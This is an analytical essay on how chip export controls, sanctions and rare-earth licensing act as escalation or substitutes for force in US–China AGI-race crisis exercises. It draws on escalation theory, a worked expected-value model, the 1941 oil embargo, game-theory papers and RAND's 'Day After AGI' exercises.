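# Export controls, sanctions and economic coercion as escalation moves in AI crisis exercises

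## The economic moves and the exercises explained

Export controls are legal rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or technology abroad, or require a license for it. Sanctions are legal penalties that cut named firms, people or states off from trade or finance. The United States and China have used both against each other in their rivalry over artificial intelligence. Both also appear in crisis exercises, which are structured role-plays where people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. In some exercises, the crisis is a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though exercises define it differently.

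A player who wants to stop a rival's AI programme might sabotage it, threaten to bomb it, or cut off its supply of chips. Cutting off chips may count as escalation, meaning a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant, even though it looks the mildest of the three. It might replace force or make force more likely. To tell which, readers need to know what these moves physically do, how quickly they do it, and who in the exercise decided what happened next.

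### From chip design to data centre

The contest is over compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments target it because they can restrict access to it. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) points out that compute is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain, whereas algorithms and know-how spread easily. That chain has several chokepoints, which are stages controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off.

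Chip production starts with design, where the four leading American firms are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Nvidia is by far the largest. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the chip supply chain, reports that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation. Three firms hold 74 percent of the market for chip-design software.

Making the chip takes a factory (a "fab") full of specialised machines. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, told a House subcommittee that five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the equipment market (*Protecting the Foundation*, 2025). They are Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the top five's share at 70 percent. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners,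 which print the finest circuits. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines still pattern most layers of every modern chip, and the ones that matter here come from Dutch and Japanese firms. But the advanced tools of ASML and Tokyo Electron contain parts that only American firms make, which gives Washington leverage over these foreign-built machines too.

Most of the fabs that make the most advanced processors are in Taiwan. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the main shortage moved from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025,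 while ordinary processor wafers were less of a constraint because AI firms could outbid phone makers for them. So a player who cuts off memory may do more immediate damage than one who cuts off the same share of wafers.

The finished chip goes into a data centre, where export controls are easier to get around because a customer in one country can rent computing power in another.

China's chokepoint is earlier in the supply chain, in rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose most valuable use is in strong permanent magnets. The metals are hard to separate and refine, though their ores are not especially scarce. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), China accounted for 60 percent of the mining of magnet rare earths in 2024, 91 percent of the refining and 94 percent of magnet production. The magnets are used in cars, weapons and data centres. ASML also uses rare earths in its lithography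 systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*, so the Dutch machines that China can't buy depend partly on metals that China refines.

### How each move works, and how fast

Under US export controls, a chip above a set level of performance needs a licence before it goes to China, and the policy for reviewing licence applications matters as much as the rule itself. An exporter should expect refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a chance under case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change took effect on the day of publication, without prior public comment, and the same law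 lets the bureau tighten controls just as abruptly.

The controls also apply abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, which Holland & Knight (2024) explain, American law can cover an item made in another country if it fits a product description and is bound for a listed destination, use or user. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the licence requirement follows the buyer's headquarters, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Malaysia. The controls rely on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after it is sold and to detect its diversion through third countries, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that they provide no way to do either. A US rule of November 2026 addresses part of this gap. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place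 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to overseas data centres and requires new licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion, which companies have 90 days to obtain.

Chip controls take effect slowly because they limit additions to a country's stock of chips without reducing the stock itself. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million for the United States, and later rules would not disable them. Halting production further up the supply chain would also take months to reduce deliveries, because chips already in production would keep arriving. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. Loosening controls can take time to increase supply too. According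 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the bureau approved licences for that many chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped."

Equipment bans are slower still, because they act on the capacity to make future chips. McGuire describes several layers of American restrictions: no advanced tools for China at all, no tools of any kind for its advanced fabs, no components for most of its toolmakers, and no servicing by Americans at advanced fabs. The servicing ban is the one that can hurt a factory already running, because installed machines need calibration, spare parts and software updates. TrendForce argues that a maintenance ban may hurt for longer than a ban on new sales, though fabs can stockpile parts in advance. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running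 without ASML's engineers. He wants tighter controls and may be too optimistic about their effect, but China does depend on those engineers.

But those engineers work for a Dutch company. A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would cover support for DUV machines already in China and give allies 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected it in November 2026. An exercise that lets the American team order a complete equipment ban on its own leaves out the problem of getting Dutch agreement.

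Blacklisting targets named firms. The main American instrument is the Entity List, and suppliers need a licence, usually hard to get, to sell controlled items to anyone on it. The United States added 140 entities in one rule in December 2024. A listing hurts a firm as soon as suppliers stop shipping, though the firm can try to evade it through affiliates that aren't on the list. The United States extended the blacklist to affiliates in September 2025, then suspended the extension for a year from that November through a notice in the Federal Register (2025), which shows that a reversal takes little paperwork. China keeps its own list and added ten American companies to it in June 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Financial sanctions are harsher. The US Treasury can freeze a firm's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, and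 within days many foreign banks can drop the firm too, because they fear losing access to dollars.

Limits on foreign access to AI models are the newest move and by far the fastest. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that another company's claim to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Two weeks later, according to Reddie (2026), the department let a list of trusted partners back in, and the order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy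 Alert (2026). Access was cut off within a day and restored within three weeks. The order covered all foreigners and did not single out China. Such limits work only on models that a company runs on its own machines, since nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded.

Rare-earth licensing is China's counterpart to the chip control. Exporters must apply for permission, and officials can grant, refuse or delay it. The IEA records that when China began requiring licences for seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, exports fell sharply that month and the next, and some carmakers temporarily stopped production. Buyers with large stocks feel the effects later (ASML said its long production cycles would let it absorb a temporary disruption). China can easily reverse the controls, though it usually does so only in part. It can suspend a rule until a fixed date, as it did with its wider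 controls of October 2025, and then extend the pause by just two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes. It can also issue general licences that cover many shipments, an option the law firm Pillsbury discusses. Tom's Hardware points out that even when a ban is suspended, the ordinary licence requirement stays in place, so officials keep their discretion.

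These differences in speed matter in a game because the length of a turn affects which moves have time to work. If a turn represents a week, an equipment ban cannot change the balance of compute before the crisis ends, so the other side is responding only to the announcement. The ban has real effects if a turn represents a year. A cut in model access or magnet supplies can hurt at either turn length.

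### Denial and coercion

Denial means withholding goods or technology to keep a rival weaker, whatever the rival does in return. It can use the same legal rule as economic coercion, so the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose that American intelligence finds a Chinese laboratory training a model to attack power grids. Washington halts chip sales and tells Beijing that they will resume once inspectors have seen the training run shut down. That is coercion, and Beijing can comply, or haggle. Now suppose that Washington halts the same sales because China is a rival and chips make rivals stronger. Beijing could close the laboratory tomorrow and the chips would still not come. It has nothing to concede, short of ceasing to be a rival. (What that does to its incentives is a question for theory.)

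American chip policy has mostly been of the second sort. McGuire says the Biden administration aimed to "deny and degrade" China's ability to make any advanced chips, and CSIS sees the purpose as raising the barriers to entry until China's workarounds collapse. Even the looser rule of January 2026 fits this pattern, because none of its conditions requires the Chinese government to change a policy. They cover American supply, shipment volumes, laboratory tests and the buyer's screening of its customers.

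Rare earths have worked more like a bargaining tool. In late 2025 China agreed to pause its sweeping controls if the United States rolled back an expansion of its own curbs, according to the White House account in Fortune (2025). The European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) notes that China had cited national security when it imposed the controls, a reason that on its own would have suggested denial. A measure can also shift from denial to bargaining when the side that imposed it proves willing to trade it away. The useful test is therefore whether that side named something that would end the measure.

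### How the exercises run

The seminar is the loosest format. A facilitator describes a situation and the participants discuss what they would do or advise, with no rules to determine the results. In a turn-based game, teams choose moves, someone works out the consequences, and the next turn starts from there. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to advanced AI, has used both formats. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that it began in 2018 as free-form role-play and got its first complete set of rules in 2019. Facilitators then ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, in which players represented governments and technology companies. Seminars are good at bringing out participants' reasons. Structured games make players deal with the consequences of their moves, but those consequences depend on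 the designers' assumptions. For example, a rule that a chip embargo delays China by twelve months teaches players what the designers believe about embargoes.

The adjudicator is the person, rule or model that decides what happens after players choose their moves. This may mean deciding separately on a physical outcome (whether the ban slowed the Chinese laboratory, and by how much) and a political one (how China responded).

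If an American team bans the servicing of chipmaking tools in China, China's response can come from another team, a script or an adjudicator. A team playing China might debate the ban and cut off rare earths. A scripted adversary, whose moves the designers wrote in advance, might surround Taiwan with ships on turn three whatever the Americans did. An adjudicator might decide that Beijing asks for talks. The written summaries might look much alike, but only the first exercise shows how people playing China responded to the ban, and even that may be an American's idea of a Chinese response. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that US citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one American party to playing a president of the other, which is a reason to be cautious about how well Americans can play China's leaders.

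### Five questions, and how to sort a move

An exercise can bear on whether economic moves replace force only as far as its published account answers these questions:

1. Which economic moves were available to the players?
2. Who chose them, and at what point in the crisis?
3. What reason did those players give?
4. How did the target answer?
5. Who decided that answer: a player, a script or an adjudicator?

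If an exercise's menu offered four kinds of sanction and one airstrike, we can learn little from a preference for sanctions, because even a player choosing at random would usually pick one.

A reader can use these answers to sort each move. A substitute is an economic move that a side makes instead of using force, and that leaves it with less reason to use force. A move in a transcript counts as a substitute if the players were discussing a military option when they chose the economic move, and then dropped or postponed that option because of the move. Tightening chip controls when nobody is considering force does not count.

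A step is an economic move after which either side is more likely to use force. The evidence for a step comes from later turns, when a side mobilises, blockades, strikes, or becomes willing to order one of these. A blockade that follows an embargo counts as evidence only if the players link the two in their own words, or if parallel groups without the embargo turn to force less often. If a script ordered the blockade, it is not evidence of a step.

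Some moves will calm one side and provoke the other. The American team might stand down its bombers because the embargo seems to be working, while the Chinese team starts loading ships for the same reason. Such a move belongs under both headings, with a note of how each side reacted. Many more moves will fit neither heading, because the game ended a turn too early or because nobody wrote down what the players said.

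## Why economic pressure might replace force or lead to it

People have hoped for more than a century that economic pressure could replace force. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson toured the United States to argue for the League of Nations, and told audiences that if its members boycotted an aggressor there would be "no need for force". In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and within five months Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Political scientists have since worked out reasons why economic pressure might either replace force or lead to it.

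### The case for a substitute

Economic measures are reversible. An official who holds up a shipment of chips can release it the next week, but nobody can undo the bombing of a data centre or the deaths of the people inside. So a government risks little by trying economic measures first, and the target has some reason to wait and negotiate. The measures are also non-lethal, at least when they cover chips rather than food or medicine. A leader whose country loses its chip imports faces angry companies, but not the public demand for revenge that would follow a missile strike that killed the country's engineers.

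Economic measures can also be tightened in small steps, which gives a government more chances to stop than an air strike does. It can slightly lower the performance limit on exported chips, see how the target responds, and then stop or go further.

The remaining premise is that economic measures signal resolve because they also hurt the country imposing them. Anyone can issue a warning, so the target learns little from a warning alone. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make one believable. A government can accept a loss now, or it can arrange things so that backing down later would damage it. A chip ban does the first, since American firms start losing Chinese sales at once. If Beijing had thought Washington was bluffing, the ban might correct that mistake before anyone mobilises.

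Some of these premises conflict. A measure that a government can impose and reverse with little loss to itself is a weak signal. The target might even read a ban as a sign that the government is accepting financial losses because it is unwilling to lose lives. Economic pressure also has to achieve enough of what force would have achieved, and soon enough to matter. If American officials believe that a Chinese laboratory is three months from a decisive breakthrough, a chip ban that would take two years to slow its work gives them no reason to stand down their bombers.

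### The case for a step

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. A state deters a rival by threatening to respond if the rival takes a certain action, then waiting. Compellence requires the state to act first, by starting something unpleasant that it stops only when the rival complies.

Economic coercion is usually compellence, which Schelling thought harder than deterrence. The target has to act visibly under pressure, which is humiliating in a way that not crossing a line isn't. It also has to believe that the pressure will end once it complies. Under denial, compliance brings no relief, so the target can only endure the controls, smuggle chips, build its own, retaliate or, in the extreme case, fight.

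Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) arranges the moves in a crisis as a ladder of 44 rungs, from the first signs of trouble to all-out nuclear war. It puts "political, economic, and diplomatic gestures" on rung 2 and a worldwide embargo or blockade on rung 20, eight rungs above large conventional war and one below a local nuclear attack meant as a demonstration. Kahn offered the ladder as a metaphor, and he didn't think a state on one rung had to climb to the next. But the gap between rungs 2 and 20 is a good reason not to treat every trade measure as mild.

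Neither book fully explains why a target would choose a war it might lose. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be some deal that both prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational states might not reach it. One is private information, since each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has an incentive to exaggerate them. The other is a commitment problem. Suppose two states could split a prize evenly today, but everyone expects one to be far stronger in five years. That state can promise to respect the even split, but nothing will hold it to that promise later, so the other may prefer to fight now, while its chances are still good.

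*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to the run-up to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) and gives more weight to commitment problems. Chip controls can create a commitment problem by design, because they are meant to leave the target weaker than it would otherwise be, and the state that imposes them can't prove that it will use its lead gently.

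This account does not explain why weak, rising states go to war. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that standard models predict peace from rising states because they gain by waiting, and they give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as counterexamples. They criticize earlier theories for not making economic growth part of the model. Growth matters here because export controls on chips affect it directly, and can persuade a country that expected to be stronger in ten years that it will be weaker.

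Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on foreign trade keeps a state peaceful as long as it expects the trade to continue. If it expects a cut-off, the same dependence makes it readier to fight, even while current shipments are at a record high. On this theory, one of the arguments that economic pressure can replace force becomes an argument that it can lead to force. A government that tightens its controls in small, careful steps may think it is showing restraint, while the target learns from each step to expect another.

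In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that finance and data flow through a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it to spy on rivals or cut them off. The targets then have a reason to build alternatives. Farrell and Newman were writing about coercion, not the causes of war, but combined with Fearon's argument, theirs implies that a state has a reason to use its hub early, before the target's alternatives reduce the hub's value. Until those alternatives work, the target is badly exposed.

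### A worked example

Invented numbers help show when economic pressure might lead to force. Suppose that a target state values success in AI at 100 and failure at 0. It can use force, perhaps by blockading Taiwan or sabotaging the leader's data centres. Force has a 0.4 chance of success and loses the target 25 either way, so it is worth 0.4 × 100 − 25 = 15. The target can also wait. If it has a 0.3 chance of catching up peacefully, waiting is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than force is worth, so it waits.

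Now the leading state imposes chip controls, and the target's chance of catching up falls to 0.1. Waiting is worth only 10 to the target, while force is still worth 15, so it uses force. The target chooses force because the controls lowered the value of waiting, not because it has become angrier or more reckless.

The general rule takes one line. Call the value of success V, the chance that force succeeds p, the cost of force c and the chance of catching up peacefully q. Force is the better choice when pV − c is greater than qV. Dividing by V gives:

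q < p − c/V

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The controls moved the target from 0.3, above the threshold, to 0.1, below it.

The same cut can remove the leading state's own motive to strike. Suppose the leader values staying ahead at 100 and loses all of it if the target catches up. If it leaves the target alone, the target has a 0.3 chance of catching up, so the leader's position is worth 70. A preventive strike on the target's laboratories would cut that chance to 0.05 but reduce the leader's payoff by 20, leaving 95 − 20 = 75, so the leader strikes. But if controls alone cut the chance to 0.1, the leader's position seems to be worth 90, and it has no reason to strike. By the same algebra as before, it strikes only when the target's chance is above 0.05 + 20/100 = 0.25.

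So the target attacks if its chance falls below 0.15, the leader strikes if that chance rises above 0.25, and neither wants a war between those values. Controls that cut the target's chance from 0.3 to 0.2 would leave neither side wanting a war, as long as the lost chip sales cost the leader less than 5. Controls that cut it to 0.1 would lead the target to attack, so the leader would never collect its 90. If the attack has a four in ten chance of success, the leader is left with 60 at best, less than it had before imposing the controls.

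A leader that knew all the target's numbers would stop at 0.2. In practice it has to guess them, and the target has a strong incentive to exaggerate how readily it would fight. There may also be no safe level. If a strike cost the leader only 5, it would strike whenever the target's chance was above 0.10, and the target would still fight whenever its chance was below 0.15, so at least one of them would want war at any level of control.

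Small changes to the assumptions reverse the target's choice:

| Assumption | Force is worth | Waiting is worth | The target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15 | 30 | waits |
| Controls cut its chance of catching up to 0.1 | 15 | 10 | uses force |
| Controls leak, and its chance falls only to 0.2 | 15 | 20 | waits |
| Chance is 0.1, but force costs 35 | 5 | 10 | waits |
| Chance is 0.1, but controls also weaken its army, so force succeeds with chance 0.3 | 5 | 10 | waits |
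| Chance is 0.1, with an even chance that the controls end soon and restore it to 0.3 | 15 | 20 | waits |
| No controls, but success is worth 300 | 95 | 90 | uses force |

The row on controls that may end soon illustrates Copeland's theory. The controls are as tight as before, but the target does not resort to force because it expects that they may be lifted. Any chance of relief above one in four would be enough to keep the peace.

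Economic coercion, unlike denial, gives the target the option of complying in return for relief. Suppose the leader offers to lift the controls in exchange for a concession that the target values at 10. Complying is then worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the target, more than either force or waiting. But if the target thinks the leader is less than 75 percent likely to keep its word, force is again the better choice. This is why Schelling emphasized assurances.

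Whether the target uses force depends as much on the value of success, V, as on the controls. If V is above 250, the target uses force even with no controls in place. If V is below about 83, it waits even when the controls are effective. Controls change the decision only between those values. V measures the gap between success and failure, so a government that regards second place as ruin has a high V even if it wants little from first place.

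Fearon himself argues that the gap is smaller than many people think. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he doubts that AGI could find and destroy every weapon of a well-prepared nuclear power, or stop every way of delivering a bomb. Even a country with a vastly larger economy could not safely invade such a rival. These limits lower the value of winning the race, and nuclear weapons also raise the expected loss from using force. If the target counts a nuclear exchange as a loss of 1,000, a 1 percent chance of one adds 10 to that expected loss, which is enough to make the target wait on the numbers above. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that either power would attack the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons, and adds that officials may dismiss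 superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe AGI will do, whether or not they are right. The same is true of players in an exercise, so a briefing that promises total dominance to the winner pushes them towards force before anyone uses chip controls.

### The oil embargo of 1941

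The embargo on Japan is the most often cited case of economic pressure leading to force. In July 1941 Japan sent troops into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar measures. Japan got around four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and within weeks those shipments had stopped. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that stocks would last about two years, or a year and a half if Japan went to war.

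Much of what followed fits the theory. Waiting became a worse option every month as the navy burned its fuel reserves. Using force was becoming less promising too, because the United States was building a much larger fleet. On 6 September an imperial conference gave diplomacy until early October, though several of those present doubted that Japan could win a long war. In return for relief, the Americans wanted Japan out of China as well as Indochina, which Japan's leaders considered too great a sacrifice.

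Japan's leaders had approved the advance to the south on 2 July, before the freeze, and had accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the army's search for economic self-sufficiency to the lessons its officers drew from the First World War. On this reading, Japan was already moving towards war, and the embargo determined when it began. The embargo may have done more than that, but we cannot know what Japan would have done without it.

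Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop the oil. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argued in the 1970s that he wanted a freeze that would let some oil through under licence, and that officials around Dean Acheson at the State Department turned it into a complete embargo by refusing to release the money to pay for the oil. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thought the firmness was more deliberate and connected it with Roosevelt's wish to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson and Utley are right, the episode suggests that leaders can't rely on economic measures staying at the level they chose, because the officials who carry them out may make them more severe.

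Chips differ from oil in ways that mostly make force less attractive. A navy burns its oil, but existing chips keep working after export controls begin, so the target country faces no date on which everything stops. Japan could seize oilfields in Borneo and Sumatra, but an army that captured a Taiwanese chip factory would still need Dutch machines, foreign parts and willing engineers to run it. Nuclear weapons, which neither Japan nor the United States had in 1941, are a further reason to avoid force.

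China, however, may not need to capture anything to gain from using force, whereas Japan could not have solved its problem by depriving the Americans of oil. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's. If China can't buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose when the factories stop production, and in a race it gains from any move that slows the leader more than itself.

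The embargo is good evidence that a government can go to war despite poor odds when economic pressure makes waiting look worse. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, and even weaker evidence of how a government would respond to chip export controls.

### What models of the AGI race include

Research on the AGI race uses much of this logic, but it rarely includes an economic move for either side. RAND, an American research organisation, has published two game-theory papers on the subject. In the first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, the other gets a smaller B, and both lose c if either has accelerated. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates still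 has a chance x, less than a half, of coming first.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but incurs the shared danger, c. If the gain exceeds c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so both race unless they estimate the shared danger at more than 16. In that case mutual caution also becomes stable, but each must still trust the other to be cautious.

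Neither country in this model can do anything to the other's programme. Abraham and colleagues mention export controls as background and don't make them a choice. To include them, a modeller would have to let one country lower the other's chance of coming first, and the model treats the two countries as identical. (They do cite earlier research on whether sanctions between racers, or changes in the cost of compute, could encourage cooperation.)

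In the repeated version by Abraham and colleagues, countries earn something each round from ordinary progress in AI, and AGI may or may not arrive. Caution is easier to sustain if it earns them more than acceleration in the meantime. If two cautious countries earned more because they traded chips and services, and acceleration would end that trade, then a government that cut the trade off anyway would remove one of its rival's reasons for caution. Abraham and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their condition for sustaining caution and is close to Copeland's.

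The second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), does let the players hurt each other. It finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Shared dangers such as misuse of AI could bring the two sides back to cooperation on nonproliferation. The abstract mentions sabotage and pre-emptive strikes but no trade measures. If a chip ban counts as sabotage, Root's result suggests that both sides would impose one and both would be poorer for it. The result would not show whether a ban made a strike more or less likely, because that requires a model in which bans and strikes are separate moves.

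*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) comes closer to the commitment problem. The leading state signals how it would behave with a decisive advantage. Its rival, which can't be sure of the leader's type, then either starts a preventive conflict or accepts the risk of letting the leader gain the advantage. The rival has no economic option in this setup, but the setup suggests another way chip controls could backfire. A leader that wants to look restrained sends a poor signal if it denies its rival the means to compete.

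*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that restraint is in every state's interest because of the danger of war. It cites *Intelligence Rising*, the AI race game described earlier, in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Chip controls are meant to make the targeted state fall behind, but it is unclear from the citation whether they did so in those games.

The best-known strategy proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), also leaves economic pressure out of its escalation ladder. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone, so each can deter the other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Their ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical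 attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They discuss export controls mainly as a way to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and they hope China will guard its own chips for the same reason.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr restates the objections that he and two RAND colleagues raised soon after MAIM appeared. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. The result could be a hair-trigger standoff. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* similarly argues that poor intelligence might lead a state to miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project.

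Chip controls avoid part of this problem because a government can impose them years ahead without knowing how close its rival is, but they also restrict harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That seems right, but it does not address the RAND group's strongest objection. A state that halts its programme under threat loses what sabotage would have taken anyway, so it has little reason to give in. Schelling's theory predicts the same problem for denial. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalating interventions would still slow the rival, push it towards less risky methods and show how seriously others took the matter.

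A chip ban seems a natural first step in such a series. Hendrycks and Khoja note that powerful states could block the supply chains for AI hardware "for months or years", and they list this among the ways in which AI development is open to sabotage. But a target that accepts this view has to treat an ordinary tightening of chip controls as the start of an attack. Mueller, by contrast, defines a preventive attack as armed force or something close to it, such as a cyberattack, and excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition. The United States and China could easily disagree about whether a ban on servicing chipmaking machines is the start of an attack or normal competition.

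Mazarr bases his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single decisive moment. In the worked example, this would mean that the target's chance of catching up never falls sharply and the value of coming first never gets very high. He wants the two countries to promise not to pre-empt each other's progress, to watch it closely, to keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and above all to make their societies and AI systems hard to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress.

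Mazarr's four elements don't include economic coercion, and he doesn't say whether tighter chip controls would break the promise not to pre-empt. That question is important because a control that kept China permanently behind would remove the condition he relies on to keep both sides calm.

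## Exercises in which simulated US officials face a scripted China

A game-theory model has to include an assumption about how officials weigh speed against safety. RAND, which published two of the models of the AGI race, also runs a series of crisis exercises called "Day After AGI", in which people do the weighing. The format comes from RAND's "The Day After" exercises, which it first used to study nuclear proliferation. *Strategic Information Warfare*, also from RAND, describes how it used them in 1995 to study information warfare through an invented conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND ran that exercise six times in about five months, revising it as it went.

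The AGI series is much bigger. Soon after the first results came out in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

### How a session works

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format most fully. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players don't have to prepare. They speak for the interests of a department but don't have to imitate anyone who has run it.

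An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. At the end the facilitator asks them to look back at their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis.

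The designers write both turns in advance, so China is a scripted adversary. Whether the players recommend a total chip embargo or nothing in the first turn, they get the same news in the second.

Each scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume that everything else stays as it is today unless they are told otherwise. In a session held in 2025, American chip controls were therefore already in force when the crisis began. A player who wanted to use export controls against China was proposing to tighten them, after the existing ones had failed to prevent the crisis.

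Most of the people playing US officials were analysts. The four runs that Smith and colleagues cover had 50 participants: seven current or former principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. One session consisted entirely of people with government experience, while another had one such person among twelve.

RAND's notetakers listened for the issues on which the players' decisions turned, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans ("playbooks") they wanted someone to write. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. That is sensible, but it makes the reports awkward to use as evidence about escalation, because the notetakers weren't listening for which moves each group recommended, or in what order. If a report in the series doesn't mention sanctions, the players may have ignored them, or discussed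 them without anyone treating the discussion as an issue, a capability or a plan.

### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to the race that theorists describe. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), a report also titled *Infinite Potential*, covers six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company crosses a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

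Both turns depend on claims that the players can't check. The twelve-month schedule might be realistic or a boast, and a company that wants public money has a reason to announce AGI early. Predd and colleagues found that players had to judge these claims before they could recommend much. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage, a lead that the second-place country could not close.

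Their guesses about that advantage strongly influenced what they recommended. Players who believed in it advocated a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of the advantage also affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but might make relations with China less stable in a crisis.

Participants also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

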